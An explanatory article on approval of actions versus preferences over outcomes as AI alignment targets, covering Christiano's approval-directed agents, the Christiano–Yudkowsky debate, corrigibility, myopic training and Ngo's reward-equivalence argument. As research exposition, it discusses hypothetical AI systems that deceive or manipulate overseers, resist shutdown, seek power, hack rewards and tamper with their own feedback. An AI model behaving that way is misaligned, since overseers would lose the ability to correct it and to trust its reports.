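# Approval of actions versus preferences over outcomes as alignment targets

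## Judging an action and judging an outcome

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, so they have to decide what a system should aim at. One option is to have it take the actions that a person would rate highly, and another is to have it bring about the states of the world that the person prefers. That person is called the overseer, but the overseer can also be a committee, a review procedure or another AI system that stands in for people. An action is one choice by the AI system, which the overseer judges when the system makes it. An outcome is the state of the world, or the stretch of history, that follows.

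People usually approve of an action because they expect it to have good results, so the two targets often lead to the same behaviour. The definitions show where they can lead to different behaviour.

### Approval as the target

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the first target, approval of actions, in a December 2014 essay. It is preserved as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering that action at length. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that chooses this way is approval-directed, and the rating is its overseer's approval.

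Arthur predicts how good Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano also allows this imagined Hugh advantages such as powerful computers, assistants or hindsight. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice. He can therefore oversee many agents at once, and the prediction can assume hours of thought about each decision even if Arthur makes billions of them.

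An approval-directed agent is easily confused with one that tries to obtain high ratings. Steven Byrnes distinguishes the two in a 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which builds on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that treats a high rating as a future event to bring about has reason to deceive or brainwash the overseer, who would then give it high marks. An approval-directed agent instead evaluates the plan by what the overseer thinks of it now, and the overseer disapproves of being brainwashed. Byrnes doubts that the training methods Christiano later proposed would work, but thinks this part of the idea may be worth saving. One difficulty Byrnes takes from Demski is that no human can inspect every plan an AI system considers, so the system needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute can be wrong.

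### Preferences over outcomes as the target

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the outcomes it predicts they will bring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines agents similarly, as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. The planning may be explicit, as in a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves, or implicit, as in a neural network that proposes a move instantly.

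Decision theory has a standard account of how such an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a decision into acts, which the decision-maker can perform, states, which lie outside the decision-maker's control, and outcomes. People prefer some outcomes to others for their own sake. They prefer some acts to others only instrumentally, for what the acts lead to. Each outcome *o* has a utility U(*o*), a number that measures how strongly the decision-maker prefers it. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the decision-maker performs *a*:

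EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, if *a*) × U(*o*)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. An agent that works for the walker therefore needs to know how much the walker prefers one outcome to another, as well as how the walker ranks them.

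Suppose an AI agent makes this choice for the walker, with the original utilities. An agent that targets the walker's preferences over outcomes applies those utilities to its own weather forecast and takes the umbrella. An approval-directed agent predicts which choice the walker would rate higher. If the walker also puts the chance of rain at 0.6, they would favour the umbrella, so both agents take it. A walker who puts the chance at 0.2 would value leaving the umbrella at 8 and taking it at 5. The approval-directed agent would then leave it at home, even though its own forecast is 0.6. It would take the umbrella if the imagined walker could read its forecast while considering the choice at length. A designer who chooses approval as the target therefore has to decide what the overseer knows when rating actions.

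How the overseer turns a judgment into a number also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under his car, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for sure whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the 1% risk of disaster. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate actions by what Arthur knew, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Alternatively, Hugh could make the ratings reflect how good or bad the results would be. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for turning back, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur turns back. With ratings like these, approval works much like expected utility, except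 that the numbers come from Hugh's judgment of each action.

A later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, compares the two designs. One picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider that action good. The other tries to maximise a utility function U, so its designer needs a scale of value for possible futures rather than a person's considered opinion of an action.

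### Act-based agents and the chess ladder

In another post on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer them to take. All three depend on the user's short-term, instrumental preferences, that is, on what the user wants done now. He calls them act-based agents.

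The same post has an example that makes the line between acts and outcomes look less firm. A machine is choosing a move in a game of chess, and its user has several preferences that bear on the choice:

- about the move: castling looks best;
- about its consequences: the user does not want to lose the bishop;
- about the end of the game: the user wants to win;
- about what winning brings at once: respect for the user's research team;
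- about the distant future: a fulfilling life.

The user could also have preferences about the separate steps of thought that produce the move, such as which lines of play the machine examines first.

Nearly every step in a chain of consequences is an outcome of the step before it and a means to the step after it. In chess, losing a bishop is an outcome of a move, but it matters to most players because it makes losing the game more likely. Winning is the goal for someone who plays for fun, but a means for someone who wants the research team to gain respect. Decision theorists can separate acts from outcomes once someone has specified where the instrumental reasons stop, which in chess could be at the end of the game or at the end of the player's life. "Action" and "outcome" are therefore two ends of a scale, and a real system can sit anywhere along it. Christiano says he does not know which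 difference along the scale is the important one. As preferences get broader, they cover a longer time span. They may also become harder to learn, and small errors in them may do more harm, but these changes need not all happen at the same point.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the research on the two targets uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using numerical scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the terms with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a score for one step, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 if it is not. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A trajectory is a sequence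 of states, actions and rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the trajectory. It often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that they count for less. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it makes possible later, and the Q-function measures this. It gives the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts optimally afterwards. (Textbooks also define a Q-function for any fixed policy, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The version with optimal play afterwards is the one that matters here.)

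Suppose the room is at 67°F, warms by one degree per step with the heater on, and cools by one degree per step with it off, and only four steps count. If the heater is turned on immediately and stays on, the temperatures are 67, 68, 69 and 70, for rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If it stays off for one step and is then turned on, the temperatures are 67, 66, 67 and 68, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The immediate reward is 0 either way, but the Q-function is 3 for "on" and 1 for "off".

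Myopic training uses only the score for the action itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the difference roughly like this:

- ordinary training maximises r(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards;
- myopic training maximises r(*s*, *a*) alone.

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *r* the reward. Myopic training is the same as using a discount factor of zero. A thermostat trained this way on its own reward would fail at 67°F, because both actions score 0 there, so the reward doesn't favour turning on the heater. Farquhar and colleagues get the missing foresight from an overseer, who adds to the reward an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing what the action leads to. For the thermostat, this could be as simple as a bonus for heating a cold room.

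Myopic training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and still write coherent paragraphs.

Long before this, people scored single actions in a system called TAMER. Human trainers gave a learning agent numerical feedback as it acted, and the agent chose whichever action it estimated would get the highest feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) observes that, because TAMER does not add up later rewards, the trainer's scores can be read as examples of the optimal Q-function. On this reading, the trainer has already considered an action's later consequences when scoring it. TAMER is an early trained system close to Christiano's approval target, though its trainers gave actual ratings and gave them quickly.

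Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. In the usual version, each complete answer counts as one action with one score, and it does not affect which question comes next. This puts ordinary RLHF near the action end of the scale, since the reward model scores the answer rather than what happens after somebody relies on it. But people can also judge many actions together, as in the 2017 work that Lambert treats as the main reference for RLHF, where they compared segments of play from Atari games.

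### An agent that deletes slow tests

Suppose, for example, that a firm has a large collection of automated tests and runs all of them whenever a programmer changes the code. This has become slow, and the programmers spend much of their day waiting. The firm asks an AI agent to speed up the testing. The agent looks for a test, or a few related tests, that seem to add little, and sends the engineer in charge a proposal to delete them, along with a short reason. The engineer approves or refuses, and the agent goes on to the next proposal.

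The engineer is the overseer. Each proposal, together with the deletion that follows if the engineer agrees, is one action, and the full sequence of proposals, replies and deletions is the trajectory. The outcome is the set of tests the firm ends up with and which faults reach its customers. The engineer wants the tests to run fast and still catch the faults that matter.

For many proposals, an agent would do the same thing under either target. If two tests check exactly the same thing, the engineer would approve of deleting one, and the firm is better off without it. If a test is the only check on customers' payments, the engineer would reject deleting it, and an agent that cared only about the outcome would keep it too. The approval target also doesn't favour giving a misleading reason in a proposal, even one that would get the deletion approved, because writing the reason is also an action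 and the engineer would rate a misleading one badly.

The two targets could lead to different actions when a test looks obsolete. Suppose the agent predicts from old failure records that the test will catch a serious fault at the end of the financial year, but the engineer would consider it clutter even after some thought. An approval-directed agent proposes deleting the test, while an agent that aims at the outcome keeps it.

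They could also differ over the combined effect of many deletions. Each deletion may remove so little protection that the engineer is right to judge it harmless on its own, but after several hundred, the firm may have fast tests that miss faults the engineer would never have agreed to miss. This is drift, a gradual movement through approved steps to a state the overseer would not have chosen. How soon it does harm depends on how much the tests overlap. An agent that compared whole collections of tests would stop deleting them once the next minute saved no longer justified the protection lost.

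Some tests belong to another team. The engineer might refuse to delete one without asking that team, even if sure that the firm would be better off without it. An agent whose utility function covers only speed and faults would delete it. The designer could add a term for how the agent treats colleagues, since an outcome can include the history behind it. The two agents would then agree about this test, but only because the designer had anticipated the engineer's objection.

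## Arguments for and against targeting actions

Christiano gave four main reasons for making approval of actions the target. An action is easier to judge than a whole future. A system that is wrong about approval should do less harm than one with the wrong goal. The designers of an approval-based system can leave more hard questions open, and the system will let people turn it off if they want to. Much of the early criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who debated the idea with Christiano in comments on Arbital.

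### What the overseer needs to know

An agent that aims at good outcomes needs a standard for what is good. One candidate is whatever people would prefer after enough reflection, but Christiano argues in his later essay on Arbital that the amount needed would be extreme. A future may span billions of years and include worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge such a future, people would have to learn things nobody knows yet and decide what kind of society they want. By contrast, to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide the system, the overseer needs to know only what the system knows.

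In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. People could find out which one with enough study, but the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the system's evidence and the time it has to think. If that evidence makes box A 70% likely, an overseer with the same evidence will favour A. An overseer who could look inside would do no harm, because the system can't tell what they would see and still expects them to favour A with probability 0.7.

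An overseer who knows less than the system may approve of the wrong action. If the system has noticed that A is heavier and the overseer hasn't, the overseer may favour B. The system will predict this and choose B against its own evidence. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the overseer thinking at least as long as the system, with at least as much evidence. He calls it an open question whether people can meet this condition, even with AI assistants explaining things to them.

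Giving the imagined overseer more time to think helps only up to a point. In his 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide they were living in a simulation. He prefers a few hours of thought under normal conditions, which would change a person's values less. But that may be too short to absorb everything a capable system knows. And if developers train the system on judgments people have actually made, those people must do the reflecting too. Christiano imagines them spending about a week on this, working with existing AI systems.

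The diamond example is also easy because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the overseer gives 1 to the right box and 0 to the wrong one, the system picks the box more likely to be right, as it should. The same all-or-nothing ratings fail in Christiano's bridge example, where waiting needlessly is a far smaller mistake than falling, so the overseer has to keep the penalty for waiting small.

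How small depends on the risk. Suppose the chance of collapse is *p*, and the overseer gives 1 to a safe crossing or a justified wait, 0 to a collapse, and 1 − *c* to a needless wait. The agent then waits when

*c* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

*c* has to be below about 0.0101 at a 1% risk and below about 0.0001 at a risk of one in ten thousand. Few people who rate actions by hand would distinguish 0.9999 from 1. The overseer could avoid such fine distinctions by rating each choice by what the agent knew, but would still have to decide whether the time saved is worth a 1% risk of collapse.

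Approval therefore has to reflect how much is at stake, so an overseer who gives it is comparing outcomes. This weakens Christiano's claim about how little the overseer needs to know, but doesn't refute it, because comparing a collapse with a delay is still much easier than comparing possible histories of the universe.

### The weaker of the agent and the overseer

The main drawback of the approach is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and its overseer. Christiano concludes that the quality of its decisions depends on the less able of the two. In chess, the agent plays moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not actually be good. In *Act based agents*, a post on the wider family of such designs, Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, but adds that this is partly why they are robust.

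Besides giving the imagined overseer more time and better tools, he has several replies, including having the overseer rate smaller steps. Someone who can't tell whether a chess move is best may still be able to tell which line of play the machine should examine next. If the machine makes billions of such choices, and the overseer thinks hard about each, the whole system could play much better than the overseer. This also assumes that well-judged steps add up to good behaviour.

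Another reply is that the overseer can improve along with the agent. An agent could advise its overseer or oversee a more capable successor. Christiano thinks the user's abilities only have to be close to the system's. It would be fine, for example, if a person needed days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds. Users could also delegate the evaluation to people they trust, such as a company's engineers.

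Byrnes describes a harder case in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, where an AI system inventing futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Its learned imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate this plan, because the real supervisor has no idea what the phrase means. Imagining that the supervisor had a few more hours to think wouldn't help much. Imagining a few years of study might, but the system would then be predicting the opinions of a person who has never existed, on a subject the real supervisor has never said anything about.

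Christiano's replies are most convincing for work that is easier to check than to do. For example, a mathematician can often follow a proof they would never have found. The replies are less convincing for long-term strategy, where an overseer may hear every reason for a plan and still not know whether it is wise. In those cases, an agent that aims at outcomes could do better if it has the right goal.

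### When the agent is wrong about approval

Christiano's second claim is that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If an apathetic overseer barely looked at actions before rating them, the resulting agent would do sloppy work, but people would soon notice, and the agent would have no flawed goal to pursue against the overseer's wishes. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people would stop the agent if they noticed.

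The agent that deletes slow tests could fail in either way. If it learned from a bored engineer's approvals, it might propose deleting useful tests and give weak reasons. With the sole goal of making the tests run as fast as possible, it would do better if the engineer never learned which faults were getting through.

In *Act based agents*, Christiano describes the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a "massive crater" of good enough ones. A system with even a vague understanding of people can guess that the user wouldn't approve of being killed. One that understands a little more will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so the user can correct its remaining mistakes.

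Christiano admits an exception, which is that the designers might accidentally define an overseer who is intelligent but has different aims from theirs. That overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to the designers, since otherwise they would find the error and fix it. He thinks a botched definition of a person is unlikely to describe another equally capable mind. He is more worried about systems that learn approval from examples, because somebody else might be able to enter the ratings.

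Yudkowsky objected that near misses could be much worse than this. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system that learned to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, for some notion of utility that roughly fits its examples. It might then kill its users, or do something else irreversible, because it predicted that they would approve.

Christiano replied that this would be an absurd prediction about any real person. People have discussed such disasters in advance and said they would want an AI system to check with them first. A system that can predict what people say about their decisions should be able to infer that someone who calls an action a catastrophic mistake won't approve of it. He also considers expected utility a very poor predictor of ordinary human choices, so a learner would have plenty of evidence against the theory. In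 a strange case, the system only has to recognise that it is unsure, even if it can't get the answer right at the first attempt.

In another exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a mistake can look absurd to a person and still be reasonable for a learner. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI system can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The system predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person can't believe the mistake, but the system had no data suggesting that the tenth barrel was different. The barrels stand for questions, especially philosophical ones, that a person's earlier answers don't settle.

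Christiano's argument is stronger on the question of killing users, because human writing contains abundant evidence that people object to it. On questions that nobody has raised before, his argument depends on whether the system can detect its own uncertainty. He suggests training a classifier to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection. This could work after nine red barrels. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such estimates, puts the chance that the tenth is different at 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the system would ask. After a thousand red barrels, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and the system would go ahead without asking. A long record of agreement can therefore make the system overconfident, unless it has some other sign that the next case is new.

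Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, argued that a system searching for the highest-rated action may find an unusual one whose rating is mistakenly high, a problem more of search than of learning. He agreed that actions close to good ones might also be good if the system picked from the kinds of action people normally take.

Suppose a predictor of approval is accurate except on one action in a million, which it rates far too highly and which would be a disaster. A system that picks an action at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one of these actions. A system that searches a billion actions will find about a thousand of them, and its top choice will probably be one. Carey mentions a compromise called quantilizing, in which the system picks at random from the best-rated portion of ordinary human actions. If it picks from the top 1%, the chance of a disaster is at most one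 in ten thousand. Quantilizing also gives up most of the benefit of searching for something better than people would do.

Christiano's best answer to this problem, in the 2014 essay, is to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. The agent would then carry out a calculation because the overseer would approve of it, so the agent would never look for errors in the ratings. This can't apply to every internal decision, because predicting approval itself takes computation. Christiano accepts that the lowest-level steps must follow a program, as they do in any computer.

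He said the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed behaviour inside it. At the time, he doubted that developers could do so by searching through possible agents and selecting those that behaved well, because an agent that maximised reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. He later withdrew this conclusion and made such training methods a priority for his research.

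Carey's objection applies to any system that searches hard for high scores from an imperfect predictor. It also applies when real people give the ratings. In the later essay, Christiano acknowledges that a system may find proposals that distort a person's judgment as soon as they are seen, and that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. This possibility also makes the agent look more like an ordinary reward maximiser, and Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have disputed how much the two differ.

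Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far experiments could settle the matter. Christiano regarded the difficulty of learning what people would object to as an empirical question. Yudkowsky feared that no test would be decisive before the stakes were very high. Optimists could say that a better predictor would fix any bad behaviour in a small system, while sceptics could attribute good behaviour to test cases that were too much like the training cases.

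### What designers can leave open

An agent with the wrong goal might never correct it, because changing the goal would get in the way of achieving it. Christiano calls this lock-in, and thinks it could also affect less obvious parts of a design, such as a bad decision theory, a bad way to handle infinite quantities, or a bad prior (the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence).

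The designers of an approval-directed agent might not have to work out the correct theory of small probabilities before building it. Suppose a different agent multiplies every utility by its probability, with no limit on how large a utility can be. A stranger promises it an astronomically large benefit in return for all its owner's money. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the benefit is large enough, the agent will pay. An approval-directed agent considering the same offer would predict its overseer's opinion of paying, and almost any overseer would disapprove.

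Christiano says that an approval-directed agent could correct flaws in its own reasoning, and could even change its overseer, if the overseer approved. Yudkowsky worries that many faulty assumptions are self-preserving. For example, an agent that uses a certain decision theory may judge by that theory that it has no reason to change. Christiano agrees, and sees this as a reason to have the agent defer to people, whose views can change. The agent could still do damage before people corrected it. Christiano answers that people could make similar philosophical mistakes without AI, so this is a separate problem. That seems right for mistakes that people take years to act on, but an AI system could act on the same mistakes much faster.

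Designers must still specify who the overseer is and what counts as reflection, and a system that predicts approval still needs its own prior. Letting the overseer choose a successor also creates a new way to lock in a mistake. A fraudster who persuades the overseer once could become the new overseer and then disapprove of ever handing control back. Designers could forbid changes of overseer, but that would lock in the original one. Christiano's argument supports leaving fewer things fixed, but doing so makes the choice of overseer more important.

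### Turning the agent off

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its owner decides they want staples instead, the system will resist being reprogrammed, because that would mean fewer paperclips. One proposed remedy is to make the system uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to learn from people. But that reason weakens as the system learns. A system that believes it already knows what its owner wants has little to gain from an instruction to stop, and may carry on if it thinks the instruction is a mistake.

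Christiano thinks that accepting shutdown follows almost immediately from targeting approval. Suppose a user firmly tells an agent to turn off, but the agent believes it could serve the user better by staying on. The agent will still turn off if the user would rate that more highly, and it needs no carefully balanced incentive to do so. Similarly, an agent that considered taking a user's brain apart to learn more about their preferences would predict that the user disapproves, and so wouldn't do it.

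The argument is sound if the agent predicts approval correctly and the overseer's judgment is their own. Carey later worked on these conditions with Tom Everitt. In *Human Control* (2023), they describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They define a version called shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. An agent that obeyed every instruction to stop, but talked its user out of ever giving one, would meet only the first part of their description. An approval-directed agent would avoid such persuasion only if it predicted that the overseer would object to it.

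There is also some tension between this argument and the claim about what the overseer needs to know. The person who presses the off switch may be frightened, badly informed or in a hurry, while the overseer whose approval the agent predicts has had hours to think and knows what the agent knows. The agent might conclude that this overseer would want it to keep running. Christiano accepts exceptions in extreme cases where the agent has good information, and expects people to allow them only when the agent's confidence is justified and the matter is urgent. A careful overseer would probably also approve of a rule that the agent stops when told to, since the agent could be wrong about when an exception is justified. Designers could avoid relying on the overseer to approve of this rule by using the approval of the person at the switch instead, but that person may know much less than the agent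 about what it is doing.

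## When approval and reward specify the same behaviour

Christiano treated approval and outcomes as two different targets. In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they can be equivalent in training, because for any ratings an overseer gives to actions, some reward function makes the same actions optimal for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted this but disagreed with Ngo about its implications.

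### Converting ratings into rewards

Write M(*s*, *a*) for the overseer's rating of action *a* in state *s*. Myopic training on these ratings teaches an agent to take the highest-rated action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to take the action with the highest Q-value, which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, *s′*:

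Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. Ngo puts M in place of Q and rearranges the equation to find the reward:

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s′*, *a′*)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the overseer rates action *x* at 5 and action *y* at 3. Action *x* leads to a state whose best action has a rating of 4, and *y* leads to one whose best action has a rating of 1. The rewards are:

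- for *x*: 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4
- for *y*: 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1

Action *y* brings more immediate reward, but *x* leaves the agent in a better position. In total, *x* is worth 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 and *y* is worth 2.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 3, which are the original ratings.

This calculation takes 4 and 1 to be the total rewards available from the next states. They are, because the formula sets the later rewards in the same way. Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step comes back at the next one, unless the agent passes over the highest-rated action. The discounted total is therefore

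M(first action) − the discounted sum of later shortfalls

where a shortfall is the best available rating minus the rating of the action the agent took. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action has no shortfalls, so it can't do better by behaving differently. (The ratings must have some upper and lower limit, so that very distant steps stop mattering.)

If chance affects where an action leads, the designer subtracts the average over the possible next states. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that the original ratings are then the only optimal Q-function for the new reward. For language models, where each token leads to exactly one next state, *From r to Q* (2024) proves that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that when chance is involved, several rewards can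 fit the same ratings. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 2 in both gives the same Q-value as a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other.

### Rewards that depend only on states

One reply to Ngo was that the conversion can fail if the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. Ngo's formula allows the reward to depend on the action as well.

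Suppose the agent that speeds up a firm's testing can delete another team's test with or without asking that team first. The engineer rates the deletion 8 if the agent asks and 2 if it doesn't. Both actions leave the firm with the same tests, and the engineer rates the best next action 5 in either case. Ngo's formula gives a reward of 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 for asking first and 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 for not asking. But a reward that depends only on states must be the same for both actions, because they end in the same state. The rewards available afterwards are also the same, so the two actions have equal Q-values whatever reward the designer chooses for that state.

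The main formal difference between approval and preferences over outcomes is that an overseer can rate how an agent does something even when the method doesn't affect the outcome.

The designer could restore the equivalence by adding to the state description a record of whether the agent asked. If the state included the agent's whole history, a reward on states could reproduce any ratings, but "outcome" would then cover everything the agent had done.

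### Whether errors in approval are safer

Shah's main argument for approval was that small errors in a reward function can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent drove in circles to collect reward instead of finishing the race. A person rating the agent's actions wouldn't have approved of the circling.

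The size of the error can't explain the difference. Suppose a delivery robot is outside a customer's door. Handing over the parcel earns 9 points and ends the job, while waiting for a step earns nothing and changes nothing. With γ at 0.9, delivering immediately is worth 9, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the designer mistakenly gives 1 point for every step of waiting, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the robot never delivers the parcel. A robot that follows an overseer's ratings also never delivers it if the overseer rates waiting 1 point too high, at 9.1 instead of 8.1.

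Shah's argument works better as a claim about which mistakes people make and notice. An overseer who keeps watching the robot would probably stop approving of waiting well before the hundredth step, while a reward function written in advance would keep rewarding it. Ngo replied that an overseer who watched an ordinary learner just as closely could notice the same behaviour and change the reward. He conceded that myopic training might be useful for forcing overseers to be attentive, but doubted that anyone would make the effort to work out the likely results of every action.

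Ngo also questioned whether approval would remain safe once it was good enough to train a capable agent. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has reason to gain power, because power helps it get more berries. If an overseer approves of actions according to how many berries they are likely to produce, the agent learns to gain power for the same reason. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove if it saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo saw no advantage in this, because a reward function could penalise the same thing.

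Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, thought that approval would produce a dangerous policy only if many separate judgments fit together. He compared rewarding an agent when he had a fun day with approving actions that he thought would lead to one. An agent maximising the reward might take over the world to secure it, but he doubted that his approval of single actions would add up to such a plan. Ngo objected that the judgments aren't really separate if each depends on the same prediction about what makes the day fun.

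Abram Demski suggested judging how dangerous an overseer's errors are by whether they are independent. Independent mistakes on different questions probably do limited harm. A wrong belief about what people value is worse if it affects many other judgments, because the resulting mistakes all push in the same direction. This test seems more useful than asking whether the feedback is called approval or reward. The equivalence between approval and reward can't settle the matter by itself, because every behaviour, including choosing at random, is optimal under some reward function, and most behaviour isn't an attempt to gain power.

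### Whether people can rate actions without estimating outcomes

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that they mainly disagreed about how people arrive at approval. Ngo thought that people naturally judge outcomes and that a useful rating of an action has to include a forecast of its consequences. Otherwise, he saw no way for an overseer to train an agent to find new strategies. For example, it was easy to write a reward for winning at Go, but rating each move by the program AlphaGo would have required people to understand the game far better than they did.

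Shah said that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. Most people reject killing one person to give the organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. He also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, because AI systems could help the overseers. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges the arguments.

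The organ example shows that people can condemn an action without forecasting its consequences. Such judgments are useful for teaching an agent what to avoid, but less useful for teaching it which of several acceptable business plans will succeed. Shah's position depends on overseers getting enough help from AI systems to judge that.

Shah supported his view that people are better at giving approval than reward by pointing to work on how people train learning agents. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes one strategy in which the trainer praises a mediocre action while it improves on the agent's current behaviour, then criticises it once the agent has learned something better. This may be a natural way to teach, but the ratings change as the agent learns. Ngo's formula needs a fixed M, so a designer would have to decide which of the trainer's changing ratings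 to convert.

### Short-sighted training and semi-myopia

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer's ratings are the Q-values of some reward function, an agent may have to work out what each action would lead to, and how good that would be, to predict the ratings in an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary learner would benefit from the same planning.

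The two kinds of training can still differ in how easily the agent learns. Shah asked why anyone who already had good ratings would convert them into rewards. The overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit for later results, and an agent trained on the converted rewards has to work it out again. Ngo agreed that a simple conversion would make training worse. He thought ordinary training would have an advantage only if the overseer used later evidence to correct earlier judgments.

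Experiments support Shah on this point. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) trained agents in 100 small grid worlds, using either the original reward or the advantage (an action's Q-value minus the best Q-value available in that state). The same actions are optimal either way, but the agents learned faster from the advantage because it shows immediately how good each action is.

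Sometimes the difference goes the other way. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a navigation task with an added reward that doesn't change which policy is best. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Stepping into lava is never the best choice overall, but the paper's analysis predicts more deaths early in training, when the agent still acts almost at random.

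Ngo illustrates what myopic training gives up with an agent that sends an email. In myopic training, the overseer must decide immediately whether sending it was good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give that action a reward of 0, then assign a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the earlier action. In a compromise Ngo calls semi-myopia, the overseer waits for the reply before rating the decision to send the email. The algorithm still reinforces each action using only its own rating, but the overseer no longer has to guess the reply.

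Semi-myopia gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate the overseer. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful, the overseer will rate every action highly, and training will reinforce them all. Shah proposed rating the actions before the series is long enough to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues go further in MONA, where the overseer doesn't observe what an action leads to. Ngo thought even a forecast could mislead an overseer, for instance if predicting the rest of an AI-written novel meant reading the propaganda in it.

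The equivalence also requires that the agent can't influence its own feedback. If an agent can raise its score by tampering at certain moments, ordinary training gives it a reason to steer towards those moments. Myopic training may reinforce the tampering when it happens, but doesn't reward the steps that led up to it. Ngo accepted this difference but thought that, with basic precautions, agents were unlikely to discover by accident how to alter the training code.

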